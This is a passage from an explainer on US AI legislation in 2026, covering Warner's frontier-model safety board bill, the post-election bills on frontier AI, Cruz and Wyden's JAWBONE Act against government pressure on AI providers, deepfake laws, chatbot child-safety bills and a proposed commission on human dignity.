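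Warner's bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models, known as frontier models, would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

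Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He said federal standards must also address "the burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and he again cited the race with China. He also objected to legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

Cruz's complaint about haste is the most persuasive of these, because Warner's bill did not have a number yet and the Senate would have passed it without amendments. But Cruz ran the committee that could have held an open markup, and he had cancelled the one he scheduled. Warner can hardly have expected to succeed, though he got Cruz's objection on the record five weeks before an election.

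The objection to concentrated authority is awkward for Cruz because the SANDBOX Act would let a single White House official overrule regulators on appeal. But his call for judges is consistent with the court challenge in his own talks. By raising the patchwork of state laws, he made clear that he still expected any safety law to include preemption.

Warner replied that he had cut the bill as far as he could and had not met a senator in either party who thought Congress should wait. He argued that if Congress got safety wrong, it might miss its chance to act on everything else, including jobs and liability. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies heading for the biggest public offerings in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their shareholders. Andy Kim of New Jersey pointed to safety incidents that AI companies had disclosed in recent weeks and said the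 bill could be part of a wider approach to keeping control.

The alternative Schatz had in mind was the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which technology executives signed that day when they met Trump at the White House. It made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Companies that wanted one national rule gained little from it, because a voluntary commitment does not displace any state law.

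Warner said he would keep pushing his AI safety bill after a Republican objection (Belmore, 2026). Schatz wanted Congress to take up the subject in the lame-duck session, or sooner if a catastrophe happened before the election.

### After the election

Since the November election, the leading proposals have moved away from Cruz's third pillar. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI as of 4 December. All three would set a federal floor without preempting stronger state laws. They would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation programme, and let the government block dangerous models.

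One of the three is a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, who had backed a three-year freeze on state laws in June. Another, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The third, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, which suggests that a bill without preemption can still get some Republican support.

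The bill that Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar were discussing is not among the three. Cruz can still hold a markup in the lame-duck session, before he loses the chairmanship on 3 January, but he would first need the agreement he failed to reach in September.

Democrat Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate majority, has promised to require independent evaluations of leading AI companies and make them liable for the risks their products create, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. He was answering a letter from fellow Democrat John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who asked for a "day-one plan" on AI regulation (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Hickenlooper would consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human direction, but he does not mention state laws.

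None of this will be easy to pass. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes. Trump could also veto any bill that passed, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the veto threat as an opening for lighter regulation.

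With 56 seats, Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to pass a bill and eleven to override a veto. Those Republicans could well demand some preemption in return, probably closer to the narrow version from September than to the moratorium. Until Congress passes a law, companies must follow the state laws, unless the Justice Department persuades a court to strike one down.

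## What does the framework propose on free speech, fraud, deepfakes and human dignity?

The framework's remaining pillars cover free speech, harmful uses of AI, and human dignity. Cruz has since sponsored bills on government censorship, children's use of chatbots, and human dignity. Two of these bills somewhat conflict, since one would stop officials from pressing AI companies to change what chatbots say, while the other would make the companies restrict what chatbots say to children.

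### How officials could censor a chatbot

The free speech pillar is mainly about jawboning, where officials privately pressure companies to suppress lawful opinions that the First Amendment stops the government from banning. The author of a deleted social media post will often notice, but a chatbot's answer has no such author. If a developer retrained its model to avoid a subject after a call from a regulator, every user would get the altered answers, and few would know about the change.

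Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes how Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, objected to chatbots ranking Trump low among presidents, which he called "censorship targeted at our President".

Officials may criticise or try to persuade a company, but they may not coerce it. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), after a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of objectionable books and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Persuasion is hard to tell from coercion when an agency with power over a company makes a polite request.

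Victims also struggle to prove what happened. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that social media users could not sue Biden officials over the removal of their posts because they hadn't shown that the officials caused those particular removals.

Cruz held two hearings on the problem in October 2025. At the first, the writers Alex Berenson and Sean Davis testified that platforms had silenced them under government pressure. Cruz warned that officials could use the same methods on AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Better Protect Americans from Government Jawboning*. At the second, he questioned Google and Meta. He said Berenson and Davis still had no good way to recover their losses, partly because the officials had left office and Congress had never provided for damages.

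### The JAWBONE Act

Cruz introduced a bill to fill that gap on 11 June 2026 with Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. Under the U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026), people could sue a federal agency or employee for coercing a broadcaster, online platform or AI provider into changing lawful content. For AI, that includes adding, altering or removing information that a system generates. People could sue over an attempt even if the company refused.

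The bill defines coercion as taking hostile action, threatening it or implying that it is possible. A court would consider the official's tone and power over the company, whether the message was private, and whether it included a disclaimer that it had no legal force. Plaintiffs could recover their losses and legal costs but not punitive damages. The government would pay on its employees' behalf unless they had acted in a "willful and wanton manner". If the government asked a judge to dismiss a case, the plaintiff could request 30 days to obtain evidence, which might help with the problem in *Murthy*.

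The bill would also create a disclosure portal. Agencies would have to record what they tell these companies about content, even if it is only a friendly suggestion, and send the records to OSTP at least every 120 days. OSTP would publish searchable summaries identifying each request to change content. It could redact some details, but the senior Republican and Democrat on the relevant committees would see the full record. The portal may help chatbot users more than the right to sue, because they can't sue over requests they don't know about.

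The JAWBONE Act covers only expression that the First Amendment protects, and courts have not settled whether that includes a chatbot's output. FIRE, a free speech group, warns that if they rule it does not, officials could dictate outputs instead of applying pressure, which the act would not prevent.

The bill has unusually broad support. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights* lists the American Civil Liberties Union, FIRE and Americans for Tax Reform among the bill's backers. NetChoice also welcomed the bill's protection for AI developers.

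The committee approved the bill 18 to 10 on 16 September 2026, with three Democrats joining the Republicans, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict 'jawboning' advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). Maria Cantwell supported a remedy for censorship but wanted to remove the references to communications with AI providers. The bill exempts lawful investigations and the enforcement of federal law, but Congress has written few federal rules for AI. Cantwell said that if an Energy Department employee asked a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium, someone could sue that employee. Cruz disagreed with her reading but promised to work with her on how the bill applies to AI. Her amendment failed 15 to 13.

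Cantwell's example overstates the danger somewhat, since a request is unlawful only if it is coercive. But the bill's definition of coercion includes implied threats, and an official who sincerely believed the speech was unprotected could still be liable. A cautious employee might decide not to call the company at all, which would be harmful if the call was about a dangerous model.

Cruz also promised a vote on a related bill from Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, at the next markup. The bill would remove a platform's legal immunity for users' posts if the platform made content decisions because of government communications, with exceptions for legitimate law enforcement and national security. This would give companies a reason to resist government pressure, but it would punish the companies that officials had pressured.

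### Does the Trump administration do it too?

Cruz blames jawboning mainly on the Biden administration. In Techdirt's *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning* (2026), Mike Masnick considers many of the claims about Biden officials misleading or false but still thinks the bill is "not bad". He expects that the Trump administration would face "a bunch of lawsuits" if the bill passed.

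When Wyden introduced the bill, his main example was Trump threatening cable companies over late-night shows. Other Democrats point to Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who has often threatened broadcasters' licences over their programmes. ABC suspended the comedian Jimmy Kimmel's show in September 2025 after Carr criticised him.

On his podcast, Cruz compared Carr's remarks to a mobster's threat. At the first October hearing, he said no official of either party should engage in jawboning, then asked where Democrats had been when Biden was president. That is a fair challenge, and the bill would apply to Carr as much as to any official from the Biden years. Applying it to Trump would be harder, because the bill doesn't mention the president and the Supreme Court has held that presidents are immune from damages suits over their official acts.

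The Cato Institute cites the export controls that the administration imposed in June 2026 on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The administration gave no public explanation, and Anthropic blocked access for all users. Cato supports the transparency in the JAWBONE Act but argues that such controls can restrict speech far more than pressure over particular content. The Act probably wouldn't cover this case unless a plaintiff could show that officials were trying to change the content of the models' output.

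Erwin, who supports the framework, also doubted that Trump would let jawboning "die out completely". The White House officially agrees with Cruz. Its March 2026 recommendations asked Congress to stop the government from coercing AI providers for partisan reasons, according to Rep. Harriet Hageman's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*. Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, has introduced a similar bill in the House.

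### Foreign censorship and NIST

The pillar's second item concerns foreign governments that censor Americans. If a foreign court orders an American platform to delete a post worldwide, Americans can't read it either. Erwin gives Brazilian judges as an example and would respond with economic and diplomatic pressure. Cruz pointed to Britain, where he said police make more than 12,000 arrests a year over speech. Most of those arrests presumably involve people in Britain, so they are weak evidence that foreign governments are censoring Americans. The JAWBONE Act wouldn't address foreign censorship, because it covers only US federal agencies and employees.

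The third item would change the AI priorities of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes voluntary guidance on managing AI risks. Trump's AI Action Plan, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from that guidance. Cruz argues that the agency's work was never really voluntary, because the Biden administration "volun-told" developers to let NIST test their products for misinformation and "harmful" speech.

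Cruz has a point, because a company may find it hard to refuse a government that can hurt it in other ways. The same concern applies to another part of the Action Plan, which says the government should buy advanced language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". An official has to decide which answers are biased, and a developer that wants the contract has a reason to change its model's answers to match. The JAWBONE Act exempts instructions about the government's own use of an AI system, so it would probably allow this condition.

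### Scams and sexual deepfakes

Under the fourth pillar, Cruz wants to update the law on impersonation scams. Fraud is already a crime whether or not the criminal uses AI, so an update would need to fill a gap. One possible gap is the impersonation of relatives. The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) 2024 impersonation rule covered fake officials and businesses, but not a caller who uses AI to copy a grandchild's voice. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists an Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act, introduced by Amy Klobuchar and the West Virginia Republican Shelley Moore Capito, who both sit on Cruz's committee.

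The pillar's other item builds on the Take It Down Act, which Cruz wrote with Klobuchar and Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent. The R Street Institute notes that it covers real and computer-generated images. If a victim sends a valid request, a platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Congress gave platforms a year to prepare, so this duty took effect on 19 May 2026. The FTC enforces it and can seek civil penalties.

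Free speech groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), warned that people would abuse the process to remove lawful material. Platforms have little time to check a request, and deleting the image is safer for them because they risk a penalty if they wrongly leave it up, while the Act protects them if they remove a lawful image in good faith. The Act also doesn't require platforms to let the person who posted the image appeal.

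These duties conflict less with Cruz's opposition to censorship than they seem to, because Congress debated the Act in public, it covers a narrow category of images, and courts can review it. Jawboning avoids those checks. But the checks don't help a person who loses a lawful post because of a false request, and that person couldn't use the JAWBONE Act against a private complainant. An appeal process and a penalty for false requests would reduce the conflict.

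Cruz wants to expand the Act's principles to protect schoolchildren, but does not say which other material platforms should remove. Deciding what to remove becomes harder as the category widens. Klobuchar told the 2025 hearing that a deepfake of her had spread online and that platforms had responded in different ways. She suggested labeling parodies, which Congress may not be able to ban under the Constitution. Congress could also let victims sue the people responsible. On 13 January 2026, the Senate passed a bill from the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin that would do this for sexual deepfakes, according to Steptoe.

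### Chatbots and children

Cruz's later work on child safety has focused more on chatbots. His CHATBOT Act, with the Democrats Brian Schatz and Adam Schiff and the Republican John Curtis, would require family accounts that let parents oversee their children's use. Teenagers would need a parent's consent to open an account, which would start with the most protective settings. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or encouraging suicidal thoughts. They would have to direct suicidal children to crisis services and notify the parents of those with family accounts.

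The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 5 August 2026. It also approved Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors and limit what chatbots remember about them. A third bill it approved, the Kids Online Safety Act from Marsha Blackburn and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, is broader. Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that the House has passed its own version of that bill, so the chambers would have to agree on a text.

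The day before the vote, McKinney (2026), writing for the EFF in *Tomorrow's U.S. Senate Vote*, called these bills "censorious and privacy invasive". The privacy objection arises because a company can't give teenagers special accounts without working out who is a teenager. The speech objection is strongest for the suicide provision, because a company that feared penalties might block a teenager from asking how to help a depressed friend. Cruz can reply that children need more protection than adults and that the bill requires only reasonable efforts. Still, he has complained about officials who restrict speech in the name of safety, and this bill would have companies restrict speech for minors on the same grounds.

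### Eugenics and a commission on human dignity

Under the fifth pillar, Cruz wants to give bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, more weight in federal policy and to oppose "AI-driven eugenics". He didn't define the term. One possible target is embryo screening, in which companies use many genes to estimate an embryo's risk of disease or its likely traits. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* calls this "consumer eugenics" and argues that AI makes it worse because opaque systems replace human judgement. A law could ban some tests, restrict how companies advertise them, or require evidence that they work.

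The bill that Cruz introduced with Raphael Warnock in July 2026 does not adopt any of them. The U.S. Senate's *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* (2026) would create a commission of 17 experts to study AI, robotics, biotechnology and related fields. The commission would hold hearings, publish annual reports and review federal science programmes when Congress asked, but it could not regulate anyone. Congress could give it $2 million a year for five years, and it would close in October 2032.

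The text doesn't mention eugenics. The closest it comes is an instruction to defend human dignity "without regard to capability or condition", which could equally support objections to screening out embryos with disabilities and to an algorithm that gives disabled patients less care.

Julian Jonker, a business ethics scholar, worried that the commission could be "fairly partisan" because one party controlled the government, according to States Newsroom's *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026). The appointment rules support his concern whoever controls Congress, because each party's congressional leaders would choose six members and the president five, so the president's side could have an 11–6 majority. Jonker also thought the bill neglected job losses and deepfakes. Vardit Ravitsky, who heads the Hastings Center for Bioethics, fully supported the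 commission but wanted AI developers on it, which the bill would allow because it lists technology among the qualifying fields.

Wesley J. Smith, a conservative writer on bioethics, welcomed the bill in Humanize's *New Bill Proposes to Establish a "Commission on Human Dignity"* (2026), but doubted that the commission's advice would become policy if it offended powerful interests. He thought public hearings might still help by drawing attention to the worst threats. He also questioned how commissioners who disagreed about what human dignity means could reach a consensus. The bill doesn't require one, since members could publish dissents in the annual report.
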